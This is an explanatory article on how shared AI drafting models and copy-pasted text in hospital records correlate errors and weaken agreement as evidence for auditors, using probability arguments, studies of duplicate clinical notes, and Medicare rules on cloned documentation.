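# Shared AI drafting and the independence of records used for oversight

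## Why overseers need records that are independent

A record is an account of an event for people who were not there. A doctor coming on shift reads a hospital note to learn what a colleague found that afternoon, and months later an insurer reads the same note to decide whether the visit justified the bill. Jurors hear a police report about an arrest they did not see. Auditors, judges, regulators, and now the engineers who run automated checks all use records to oversee other people's work. They can seldom observe the event itself, but they can compare one record with another. If a nurse's entry and a pharmacist's entry give the same dose, the dose is probably right. If the entries differ, somebody should find out why.

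The comparison is much less useful when both entries came from the same text or the same software. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text that produces new text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A drafting model is a language model that writes the first version of a record, which a person then edits and signs. In medicine, it is usually part of an AI scribe, which is software that records a visit, transcribes the speech and uses a language model to draft the clinician's note. Each clinician still signs their own note, but all the clinicians in a hospital may be starting from drafts written by the same model.

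### Agreement as evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates auditors of US public companies. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, auditors generally treat evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it alone, and original documents as more reliable than copies. When one source contradicts another, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict. More evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". An amendment adds a requirement for electronic information that a company received from someone else and provides to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company processed it, and must test either the information or the company's controls over it. The amendment applies to fiscal years beginning on or after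 December 15, 2025, according to a PCAOB release (2025).

A single witness in court may well be mistaken, but twenty who all say the same thing probably are not. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) examine this intuition in *Independent Opinions?*. The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained it in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. When several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, each could have told many different false ones, so the truth of the story explains their agreement better than coincidence does. The argument works only if the witnesses are independent, because witnesses who have all heard the same false story can agree on it without any coincidence.

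Software that merges databases often uses a cruder version of the same idea and takes whichever value most sources give. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give a small example of how this goes wrong. Three databases list the affiliations of five researchers. The first is right about all five, the second about three, and the third about only two. A vote among them finds the correct answer for four researchers and ties on the fifth. If two more databases copied from the third are added, the vote is wrong for three of the five researchers, and a program that only counts votes cannot detect the error.

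### What independence means

Two records are independent if, given the facts, an error in one makes the same error in the other no more likely. In symbols, let A be the fact, and let E1 and E2 be the events that the first and the second record contain it. Independence then requires

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A).

The jurors' verdicts need to be independent only given the facts. Two competent jurors will often reach the same verdict because both respond to what the defendant did, so agreement alone doesn't show a lack of independence. But once the overseer knows the facts, learning one juror's verdict should not help predict the other's.

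People who never influence one another may still not be independent in this sense, because common causes can make their judgments correlate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who never influence one another but who all see more good in a defendant when the sun is out. On a sunny day they all lean toward acquittal, so they make the same mistake if the defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) includes shared evidence, a shared language and shared methods among such common causes. A shared drafting model is another, since two clinicians who have never met or read each other's notes may sign the same mistake if the model made it in both drafts.

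An overseer who knows what the drafts contained can formally restore independence, because given the drafts, one clinician's uncorrected error gives no further information about another's. But when a draft contained a plausible error, most of the people who signed it may have left the error in, and the majority is then wrong. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a tension between independence and competence: the more common causes one holds fixed, the more often one encounters situations where the voters are usually wrong.

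### Wording, errors and observers

A shared drafting model can affect how similar records sound, whether they are wrong in the same places, and whether a reader can tell who observed what. One of these can change without the others.

Suppose two nurses measure a patient's blood pressure ten minutes apart, each with her own cuff, and type the result into the same form. Their entries are identical except for the initials and the time. This text similarity, meaning shared wording, is harmless here because one nurse misreading her cuff doesn't make the other more likely to misread hers, and the initials show who took each reading.

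If two nurses use the same faulty blood pressure cuff, which reads twenty points too high, both of their notes will be wrong in the same direction, even if they choose their own wording and it is clear who made each observation. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than the separate error rates would predict. A shared drafting model can cause the same problem. If it changes a spoken "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty" in two clinicians' notes but phrases the sentence differently each time, a search for matching text will not find the shared error.

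Finally, suppose a doctor's note contains the line "the left knee is swollen". The doctor may have felt the swelling, or the patient, or a daughter on the phone, may have mentioned it. The drafting model wrote all three kinds of statement in the same flat clinical voice. A physiotherapist examined the knee and described it in quite different words. Both notes may be correct, and each author's mistakes may be unrelated to the other's. Still, an auditor cannot tell whether both professionals examined the knee or only one did, and a lawyer would not know whom to question about the swelling.

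Text that hospital staff paste from an earlier note into a new one can do all three at once, which helps explain why people treat them as one. Separating them matters because shared wording is the easiest to measure but a poor proxy for shared errors. Dong and colleagues look at the errors. Accurate sources will share many true values even if they are independent, but independent sources will seldom share a false one, because there are usually several ways to be wrong. Many shared false values are therefore good evidence of copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes this as the main principle behind copy detection. It also notes the case in which several sources copy from one, which is close to the situation of clinicians who use the same drafter.

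But somebody has to know which values are false. Dong and colleagues estimate the truth from the sources themselves, alternating between estimating how accurate each source is and how likely each value is to be true. If nearly every source had the same drafter, a shared error would look like the consensus. Detecting that error requires a reference standard, a source outside the record such as a recording or a medication log.

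### What a second record is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a consistent reasoner's belief in a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a nurse gave a particular dose, which is odds of 1 to 9. The probability that a record shows the dose as given is 0.9 if she gave it and 0.1 if she did not. One record showing the dose as given therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes the odds even and raises the auditor's estimate from 10 to 50 percent.

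If two independent records both contain the statement, the probabilities multiply. The ratio is 0.81/0.01 = 81, so the odds become 9 to 1 and belief reaches 90 percent.

Now suppose both records reproduce a single draft half of the time, and the authors write separately the other half. If the nurse gave the dose, both records contain the statement with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. If she did not, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. The ratio is about 15.5, which raises belief that she gave the dose to only 63 percent. If both records always reproduce the draft, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.1 = 9 and belief returns to 50 percent, the same as with one record. More records copied from that draft would not raise it.

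Copying weakens agreement as evidence mainly by making shared errors more common. Half-copying raises the probability that two records are both right only from 0.81 to 0.855, but it makes them five and a half times as likely to both be wrong. It also removes warnings of error. Independent records with these error rates contradict each other 18 percent of the time, half-copied ones 9 percent of the time, and fully copied ones never. An auditor who follows up discrepancies would find fewer of them and might reasonably conclude that the record-keeping had improved, even though each record is as likely to be wrong as before.

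The loss is greater for facts that can be wrong in several ways, such as a dose, than for yes-or-no facts, where two wrong answers always match. If there are five equally likely wrong values, as in the simplified model that Dong and colleagues use, two independent records with a 10 percent error rate share a wrong value with probability 0.1 × 0.1/5 = 0.002. Half-copying raises that to 0.051, about twenty-five times as much. A common draft therefore does the most damage to detailed agreement, which should be the most persuasive kind.

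### Counting records that share errors

For more than two records it helps to have a single number. The effective number of records is how many independent records would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish worked out in the 1960s how much precision a pollster loses by interviewing people in clusters, such as neighbours, whose answers resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to errors. With n records and an average correlation r between the errors of any two of them, the effective number is

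n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of n independent errors, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, which Kish called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent records whose average would be equally precise. In an example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a correlation of only 0.05 within clusters of twenty learners gives a design effect of 1.95, so each cluster is worth about ten independent learners.

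If each record has error rate e and both reproduce the same draft a fraction c of the time, both are wrong with probability ce + (1 − c)e². This exceeds e², the probability for independent records, by c × e(1 − e). Dividing the excess by the variance of a single record's error, e(1 − e), gives a correlation of c, so the half-copied records above have r = 0.5.

Ten records at r = 0.5 have an effective number of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred have 1.98. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so any number of records at r = 0.5 can count as no more than two independent ones, and at r = 0.2 as no more than five. Decision analysts knew of this limit long before language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". More recently,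 Kohli estimated that nine AI models that grade text amount to about two independent votes.

The effective number describes only the precision of an average. Two records at r = 0.5 have an effective number of 1.33, but their likelihood ratio of 15.5 is what about 1.25 independent records would give. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the number does not predict how often a majority will be right. The literature on voting is a better guide to that question. It starts from Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which says that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, considered voters who are not independent. The published version of 1992 showed that the theorem still holds if the average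 covariance between votes is small enough, but it fails when common causes are stronger. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue for the more modest and realistic conclusion that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

### When a shared drafter helps anyway

Overseers need records to be accurate as well as independent. Two independent reports that are each no better than a coin toss are still no better than a coin toss when combined, since a likelihood ratio of 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. A drafting model may well make fewer mistakes than people writing the records themselves. For example, a clinician who writes up twelve visits from memory in the evening forgets things that a recording would have kept. Overseers have to judge whether any drop in the error rate makes up for the rise in correlation.

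In the table, the auditor's starting belief is still 10 percent. Each record is wrong at the stated rate whether or not the nurse gave the dose, and r = 0.5 when the records share a drafter.

| How people write the records | Error rate | Belief after one record | Belief after two that agree | Both wrong | Records differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1.0% | 18% |
| From a shared drafter | 10% | 50% | 63% | 5.5% | 9% |
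| From a shared drafter | 4% | 73% | 83% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| From a shared drafter | 1% | 92% | 96% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A drafter that cuts errors from 10 percent to 4 percent clearly helps anyone who reads a single record, such as the next doctor on the ward, but it hurts an auditor who compares two. Agreement between the records now justifies 83 percent confidence instead of 90, and both records are wrong together twice as often, which no comparison can catch. At a 1 percent error rate, the auditor benefits too. For two agreeing records, the auditor breaks even at an error rate of about 2.3 percent, so the drafter needs less than a quarter of the separate authors' error rate before the comparison is as informative as it was.

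With more records, a shared drafter must be much more accurate to make up for the lost independence. A majority of nine independent records, each wrong 10 percent of the time, is wrong about 9 times in 10,000. If a shared drafter lowers the error rate to 4 percent but all nine records reproduce its draft half of the time, the majority is wrong about 2 percent of the time, more than twenty times as often. The drafter's error rate would have to be below 0.2 percent to break even. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* reports a similar result for people who make a combined forecast. The most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members are least correlated with one another should dominate in a large group.

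Measurements on AI graders show that a panel with less correlated errors is sometimes more accurate and sometimes less, as the arithmetic suggests. Hossain and colleagues compared a panel of three leading models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56, with a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.19. On a general test of picking the better of two answers, the leading models averaged 92 percent accuracy and the mixed group 78 percent, and the leading panel's majority vote was slightly more accurate, at 93.3 percent to 91.5. On a safety test, the individual averages were closer, at 71 and 67 percent, and the mixed panel's majority vote was more accurate, at 71.3 percent to 68.0. These gaps of two or three points, on 400 and 300 items, are too small to settle much by themselves, but they fit the expected pattern, since the correlated panel did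 better only on the test where its members were much more accurate individually.

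## Copied text in hospital records

Hospital notes shared errors long before AI drafting, because clinicians paste text from old notes into new ones. Electronic records in the US still follow the paper-chart practice of having each clinician write a separate note for each encounter, and a patient who stays in hospital gets a new progress note every day. Most of the patient's information stays the same from one day to the next, so a doctor with many notes to finish copies the previous day's note and updates it, but may miss something that has changed.

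### How much of the record is duplicate

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia made the largest count in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022). They analysed all the electronic notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The 104 million notes covered almost two million patients and contained 33 billion words, of which 50.1 percent duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Of the duplicate text, 54.1 percent matched something by the same author and 45.9 percent matched a note by someone else. About 23 percent of all the words (0.501 × 0.459 = 0.23) therefore repeated another person's note.

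To find duplicates, a program slides a window ten words wide along each note, one word at a time. If the same ten words appear in the same order in an earlier note on that patient, or earlier in the same note, the program marks all ten as duplicate. Suppose a resident, meaning a doctor in specialist training, writes this on Monday:

> Slept well. Continue heparin injections twice a day to prevent clots and recheck potassium tomorrow.

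On Tuesday another resident writes:

> Mild nausea overnight. Continue heparin injections twice a day to prevent clots and recheck sodium tomorrow.

Not counting punctuation, Tuesday's note has sixteen words, so the window has seven possible positions. Only the windows that start at "Continue" and "heparin" match Monday's note, because each of the others includes "overnight" or "sodium". The two matching windows cover the eleven words from "Continue" to "recheck", so the program counts 11 of 16 words, or 69 percent, as duplicate. Both notes contain "tomorrow", but the program counts it as new because no matching window includes it.

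The second resident might instead have written "keep giving heparin twice daily against clots, repeat sodium in the morning". The program would then find no duplication, even if she had taken the heparin plan from Monday's note without checking it. Steinkamp and colleagues think their figure is probably too low for this reason. Templates can raise the figure. If two doctors each insert the hospital's standard phrase "lungs clear on both sides, heart sounds regular, no murmurs, abdomen soft", the program treats the later one as a copy, even if both doctors examined the patient.

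Researchers can distinguish pasted text from template text by checking whether the same sentence appears in other patients' notes, where a template would also put it. *Following the money* (Zhang, Shubina and colleagues, 2013) applied this test to sentences about diet, exercise and weight loss in the notes of patients with diabetes. Repeated sentences appeared 76 times as often in the same patient's notes as in the same doctor's notes on other patients, so nearly all of the repetition came from pasting. That result covers one kind of sentence in one record system, and the proportion could be quite different for physical examinations, which doctors often write from templates.

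Measuring repeated meaning is harder than measuring repeated words. For *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (2017), Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues asked four final-year medical students to mark what was new in each of a series of hospital notes. The students agreed on only 68 percent of sentences. A program trained on the corrected markings then estimated that 68 percent of sentences in inpatient notes, and 61 percent in outpatient notes, added nothing new of clinical relevance. These figures are higher than those from Pennsylvania, as expected if exact matching misses paraphrase, but the difference could also reflect the choice of patients, who were all transplant recipients with long records, and the counting of sentences instead of words.

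A drop in copied wording is just as hard to interpret. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found less copied-forward text in emergency department notes that clinicians wrote with an AI scribe. The researchers did not check whether those notes were accurate.

In Pennsylvania, the duplicate share of the text rose from 33.0 percent in 2015 to 54.2 percent in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact of the collection's start date, January 2015. The program could compare a note from February 2015 with only a few weeks of earlier text, but it could compare a note from 2020 with five years of it. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) compared each of nearly 3 million outpatient notes with only the patient's previous note, so its results depend much less on how far back the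 collection goes. The median share of identical text rose from 47.9 percent in 2009 to 58.8 percent in 2018. Duplication probably did increase, but more slowly than the Pennsylvania figures suggest.

### Tracking each character to its source

Matching words can only suggest copying, but some record systems log it. Dean (2018) explained in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* that the system made by the company Epic can identify the source of every character in a note, though she knew of very few organisations that used the feature to improve their notes.

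*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used Epic's logs to study 60,127 daily notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. It sorted the characters into copied text, which the note's author selected elsewhere in the chart and pasted; templated text, which the system inserted automatically; and direct text, which the note's author typed or dictated. Residents' notes were 50 percent copied, 34 percent templated and 16 percent direct. Attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, wrote notes less than a fifth as long, and 17 percent of their text was copied.

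Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of characters in residents' notes rose from 42 to 56 percent, while the share residents composed directly fell from 18 to 9 percent. On days when residents had more notes to write than usual, their notes were longer and contained a smaller share of direct text.

The logs separate pasted text from templates, which the ten-word window cannot do, but they don't always identify the person who first wrote a sentence. Grattan and colleagues warn that Epic may list an intermediate author as the source. Steinkamp and colleagues' method has the same problem because it treats the most recent matching note as the source. If one doctor writes a sentence on Monday, a second pastes it on Tuesday, and the second doctor pastes it again on Wednesday from her own Tuesday note, either method may record Wednesday's sentence as the second doctor copying herself. The share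 of duplicate text that began with somebody else could therefore be well above 45.9 percent.

### Errors in the copied text

To measure errors in copied text, Grattan and colleagues randomly selected 180 residents' notes from 2022 and excluded seven because the patient left the unit that day. With the rest of each note masked, a single reviewer compared the copied text in the remaining 173 with signed orders, the log of medications given, radiology reports and other primary data from the 24 hours before the author finished the note. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes, an average of about three per note across all 173.

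| Type of error | Number | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | Something happened and the text leaves it out | The patient has an order for the antibiotic ampicillin, but the plan does not mention it |
| Commission | 143 | The text describes a different action from the real one | The text has the drug quetiapine on hold, but the patient is still receiving it |
| Temporal | 58 | The text describes a situation that has since changed | The text has the team stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, but they have restarted it |

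Temporal errors were the only type more common in notes with a larger share of copied text, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Grattan and colleagues do not explain the difference in detail, but the definitions suggest a reason. Copying can keep a sentence in the daily notes after the situation it describes has changed, so notes with more copied text may contain more outdated sentences. Temporal errors were also somewhat more common when the patient had been in the hospital longer (0.15), and less common in notes with more templated text (−0.19), which the system can fill with current results.

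A resident can make an error of omission or commission without copying anything, by forgetting the ampicillin while typing a plan from scratch or by writing down the wrong action in the first version. Pasting carries such a mistake into later notes, but the amount of pasted text is a poor guide to whether somebody made the mistake in the first place. A modest effect of copying on these errors would also have been hard to detect in this sample, because every note contained copied text and the share was between 42 and 67 percent in the middle half of the notes.

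The correlation of 0.22 is weak. It accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the rankings, and chance may have contributed to it, because the team tested about twenty correlations. The distinction between the error types is also unclear. One of the paper's examples of a commission error is "No new imaging", which a resident had copied from a two-day-old note although the patient had had two X-rays in the last 24 hours. The phrase may well have been true when it was first written. If the reviewer classified other outdated sentences the same way, copying caused more of the 143 commission errors than the correlation implies.

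The count of omissions, however, may be too high. If a resident pasted yesterday's plan and typed "start ampicillin" underneath, the reviewer, with the typed line masked, could have recorded ampicillin as omitted even though the full note included it. The reviewer must also have missed some errors, because no order or laboratory result can confirm what a patient said about her pain that morning.

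Masking the other text also left the study with no uncopied text for comparison. Of the notes, 86 percent had an error in their copied text, but typed text might contain just as many errors per line. The link between temporal errors and the share of copied text is the only result that partly separates the effect of copying from the difficulty of describing a very sick patient accurately.

Grattan and colleagues estimated how often a single note contains errors, but their random sample of fifteen notes from each month was not designed to follow particular errors from one note to the next, and they did not do so. Steinkamp and colleagues followed words from note to note but did not check whether any of them were true. Neither study therefore measured how often two notes about the same patient contain the same error. An auditor who compares notes needs this number most, because it is required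 to calculate how many independent records the notes are equivalent to.

### One observation in many notes

*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes how copying spread an error through one patient's notes. A 77-year-old woman came to a teaching hospital with dehydration after chemotherapy. She had once had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the admitting intern wrote that she would receive heparin to prevent another, but nobody ordered it. The next day a different team took over, and its intern pasted the plan into a new note. The same text went into the notes on four consecutive days, and the resident and the attending physician cosigned it. Two days after she went home, she returned with a pulmonary embolism. Someone then looked closely at the medication record for the first time and discovered that she had never received the heparin.

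An auditor reading the chart during that first stay would have found at least five notes from two teams, written or signed by four clinicians, that all had heparin in the plan. But every note after the first reproduced the same sentence, so the effective number of records was 1, and that record showed only an intention to give heparin. Reading more of the notes would have made the auditor more confident without adding any information. Checking the medication record would have exposed the mistake.

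When clinicians copy their own notes from day to day, an old finding looks as if they keep confirming it. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a review of research up to early 2015, describes a comatose patient whose daily notes said "postoperative day 2" for five and a half weeks. A physician who relied on the notes told the family that he had just had surgery, and never regained their trust. A reader could have caught this error by comparing two of the notes, because a patient cannot be two days out of surgery on two different dates. Most stale statements, such as "wound healing well", are harder to catch.

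Copying from a colleague makes one person's finding look like two people's. This matters most for the physical examination, where authors are supposed to report their own findings. In the Oregon sample, 76 percent of the notes had copied text in the examination section. In 25 percent, part of the section came from another author, and in 10 percent all of it did. The resident may have examined the patient, found nothing different and pasted the earlier wording to save time, or may not have examined the patient. The note looks the same either way, which is one reason payers object to such notes. In a survey of 143 dermatology residents that Tsou and colleagues cite, 83 percent said they had copied a previous author's account of a patient's history without confirming it was accurate.

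A signature also doesn't show who observed what. Hirschtick (2012) argues in *Sloppy and Paste* that signing a handwritten note used to mean taking responsibility for everything in it. An electronic signature seems to him to mean only that the author has pasted the old text accurately, which leaves unnamed earlier authors responsible for its content.

### How an error outlives its correction

Hirschtick describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His medical history listed "PE". The physician took this to mean a pulmonary embolism and ordered a scan to look for another, but the patient said he had never had an embolism. The physician searched back through almost ten years of notes and found that "PE" had originally stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted the letters under the wrong heading, and other clinicians had kept copying them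 into later notes.

The physician corrected the record, but Hirschtick doubts that the correction would last. Many notes contained the false history of embolism and only one corrected it, so the next doctor might easily copy from an older note. Copied databases can outnumber accurate ones in the same way, but here the copies also keep producing new copies. Suppose ten old notes contain the false history and one new note contains the correction. A doctor who opens one at random has a ten in eleven chance of finding the false version, and if she pastes it into today's note, the error is again the most recent entry. Steinkamp and colleagues write of "viral copies of errata" that can become impossible to correct because there are too many of them and clinicians have no way to mark them as wrong.

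Even an absurd error can remain in a record for years. PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, published on a US government website about patient safety, describes a man whose record included a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. Clinic staff had pasted in the history of his wife, who often came to appointments with him. The error stayed there for several years, until a physician new to the practice noticed it. A new reader would have no reason to suspect a wrong but believable history, such as an embolism in an elderly man.

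The "PE" error also shows that the amount of duplicate text is a poor measure of the damage. A ten-word window would mark the two mistaken letters as duplicate only if the words around them also matched, and even then they would add almost nothing to the total. A pasted paragraph about an operation the patient really had would add far more and do no harm.

### The case for copying

Clinicians copy text for good reasons. An allergy, an old operation or the reason a patient stopped taking a drug can matter for decades, but probably nobody will read about it in a note from six years ago. Pasting it into today's note keeps it visible. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at an academic centre in Oregon. One called carrying notes forward "the backbone" of charting for hospital patients, because it helps team members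 continue one another's work. Others preferred to paste a radiologist's report word for word, since a paraphrase might change its meaning. All the interviewees also acknowledged that copying can put errors into notes, and some admitted that they had forgotten to update pasted text.

A doctor who retypes a list of twelve medications from an old note will sometimes get a dose wrong. Pasting the list avoids that, but as with any shared source, the new note repeats whatever mistakes the old one had. That risk is worth taking for a past operation that someone has already verified, but not for this morning's examination, because the reader wants to know what has changed. Hersh similarly would let physicians copy verified history freely, with attribution, but not recent findings that are likely to change.

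Steinkamp and colleagues argue against an outright ban on copying because a ban would scatter information over more notes. They measure scatter as the number of notes a clinician must read to find 500 words of new text. Telephone notes in Pennsylvania averaged 42 new words, so a reader would need about twelve. The long note a doctor writes when admitting a patient averaged 798, so less than one was enough. Most types of note had either a lot of duplication or a lot of scatter. This gives the argument some support, but the notes being compared have different purposes. A telephone note is short because the call was short, and the comparison can't show what doctors would write about a hospital patient if they couldn't paste.

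Grattan and colleagues report evidence that bans on copying have reduced hospital readmissions, but say the bans have not durably stopped clinicians from copying. Steinkamp and colleagues propose changing the record itself to a single document about each patient, which the whole team edits and which keeps its earlier versions. A lasting fact would then need to appear only once, so a correction would change the only copy and nobody could mistake repetition for confirmation. Their paper lists two companies, River Records and TrekIT Health, among its affiliations, which readers may want to bear in mind when weighing a proposal for new software, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

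### Evidence of harm to patients

There is little evidence that copying harms patients. Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications and found only two studies that linked copying to clinical outcomes. In one of them, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) searched the records of 212,165 primary care visits, mainly for patients who had unexpectedly needed more care within two weeks. Physicians reviewed a selection of these records and found 190 diagnostic errors. The clinician had pasted earlier notes into the visit note in 7.4 percent of the 190 cases, and copying mistakes contributed to the error in 35.7 percent of those.

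That works out to 14 cases with pasted notes and 5, or 2.6 percent of the 190 errors, in which copying played a part. The percentages are easy to misread. Dean wrote that experts had attributed more than 35 percent of all the errors to copying, which is about fourteen times too high. The five cases show that copying can contribute to a missed diagnosis, but not that it makes one more likely, because Singh and colleagues do not report how often clinicians pasted notes in visits that went well.

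Case reports show more clearly how the harm happens. Tsou and colleagues describe an infant with a fever whose first note recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the family had recently travelled to a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied that statement from visit to visit for two weeks, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis. The child survived with lasting disabilities. Clinicians could have asked about travel again at each visit, but the pasted line made it look as if someone had. Case reports don't show how often such harm occurs, however, and none of the twelve copying incidents that healthcare providers reported to one safety organisation between 2013 and 2015 involved serious harm.

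The other study in the review, by Turchin and colleagues, examined advice to patients with diabetes about diet, exercise and weight. When doctors recorded the advice in new words, each additional episode of counselling per month was associated with a more than fourfold increase in the rate at which patients reached their blood sugar target. Counselling recorded in copied sentences was not associated with any difference in that rate. Doctors who write a new sentence at each visit may be more attentive in other ways, or may have more motivated patients, so the copying itself may not have affected blood sugar. But Zhang, Shubina and colleagues, whose team included Turchin, take the result as a sign that copied sentences may not always reflect what happened at the visit. If a sentence about exercise appears in the note whether or not the doctor and patient discussed it, the sentence is almost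 no evidence that they did.

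## Cloned notes in billing audits

Copied sentences also worry insurers, because a clinician's note is the evidence for a bill. In the US, a doctor sends the insurer a claim with the patient's diagnosis and a code for each service. Outpatient visits have five levels of complexity, and higher levels typically pay more, according to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, generally pays a claim before anyone reads the clinician's note. It cannot check all of the millions of claims it receives, so it relies on clinicians to bill truthfully, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Dr. Ameet Vohra* (2025), a complaint against a wound care company. A Medicare contractor may later ask for the notes behind a sample of claims. The auditor has to judge from those notes whether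 the clinician gave each service and whether the patient needed it.

In a billing audit, the clinician has to prove that the claim was justified. In 2019 a contractor rejected all 81 claims that it sampled from a diabetes and osteoporosis clinic, partly because the notes were hard to read and gave no reason for the laboratory tests, though the clinic may have had good reasons. In 2021 the contractor rejected all 33 claims in another review and told the clinic that notes should make the patient's symptoms, findings and treatment "abundantly clear" to an outside reviewer. Medicare withdrew the clinic's right to bill, and a judge at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) upheld the withdrawal in May 2025.

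### What payers mean by cloning

Auditors call a medical note "cloned" when it is so similar to other notes that it does not show what happened at that visit. National Government Services, a company that processes Medicare claims, set out its policy in *Cloned Documentation Could Result in Medicare Denials for Payment*. It considers a note cloned if the wording is "exactly like or similar to previous entries", or exactly the same from patient to patient. This includes handwritten notes and preprinted forms. The company calls such notes a misrepresentation of medical necessity and warns that it will deny payment for the services and recover any money already paid. Penn (2012) quoted the same warning in *Cloned EHR notes lead to denials, CMS contractor says*, so the policy is much older than AI scribes.

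Palmetto GBA, another contractor, is a little more lenient. In *Medical Record Cloning*, it accepts pasting and templates as ways to write a note but would not expect a patient to have exactly the same problem at every visit. Priority Health, a private insurer, repeats much of the contractors' wording in *Use of cloning in electronic records*. Because the policies are near-copies, their agreement shows that one definition has spread, not that three payers reached it independently.

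The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) uses "cloning" as another name for copying and pasting, which is an action by the clinician, whereas the contractors define it by how the notes look. The difference hardly matters for pasted notes, but a language model can reuse old content without leaving matching text.

The inspector general also asked 18 Medicare contractors what they could detect. Nine said they could identify copied language in electronic records, and fifteen said they could identify overdocumentation, which means adding false or irrelevant material to make a bill look justified. An auditor can spot overdocumentation in the record for a single claim, but usually has to compare several claims to find copying. Only three contractors said they used audit logs, which record who changed an electronic note and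 when. The contractors' answers date from 2013, and nobody verified them. At the time, only a quarter of the hospitals in a companion study had a policy against copying and pasting, according to Federal Times' *OIG* (2016).

### From matching notes to a denial

Suppose an auditor has four notes on a patient with knee pain, and the paragraph about the examination is identical in all of them. People seldom write the same paragraph four times from scratch, so the auditor infers that it came from a common source, such as an earlier note or a template. If the paragraph would have appeared whether or not the clinician examined the patient, it isn't evidence of an examination. The auditor then disregards it and denies the claim if the rest of the note doesn't support the bill.

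The auditor has not shown that the doctor skipped the examination. A doctor who examined the knee every time can still lose the payment because she has not documented it. An accusation of fraud under the False Claims Act, the law the government uses against false bills, also requires that the person knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth.

The more often honest notes match, the less matching text should change the auditor's view of what happened. Say the auditor starts out 95 percent sure that the doctor examined the knee. If doctors who do the examination produce an identical paragraph 10 percent of the time, and doctors who skip it do so 90 percent of the time, the auditor's confidence should drop to 68 percent. If the practice uses a template, so that 80 percent of genuine examinations also produce the identical paragraph, confidence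 should drop only to 94 percent.

An auditor therefore has to consider the innocent explanations before reading much into the match.

| Explanation | What looks alike | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Normal findings in many patients' notes | Whether abnormal findings replace the standard phrases when patients have them |
| Stable illness | History, diagnosis and plan in one patient's notes | Whether weight, blood pressure and test results still vary from visit to visit |
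| Shared software | Layout and phrasing in many clinicians' notes | Whether the details under the common phrasing fit each patient |
| Pasting without a new examination | Everything, including details that ought to change | Audit logs, and records that other people made |

Some auditors already make these distinctions. In AAPC's *Cloned Notes Can Lead to Inaccuracies*, the audit consultant Terry Fletcher says that practices with the same software will have many similarities, but that payers look for identical text in different patients' records. National Government Services lets doctors leave an unchanged history out of the new note if they record that they reviewed it and give the date and location of the earlier entry. This is better evidence than a pasted history because a reader can see which part is old. Medical directors of Medicare contractors warned that recording the same time for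 every encounter can raise suspicion, according to DecisionHealth's *Contractor medical director* (2026). *Probe Review (Service Specific)*, an older set of instructions for Medicare reviewers, lists outside evidence that can support a claim, including nursing home records, test reports and other professionals' records.

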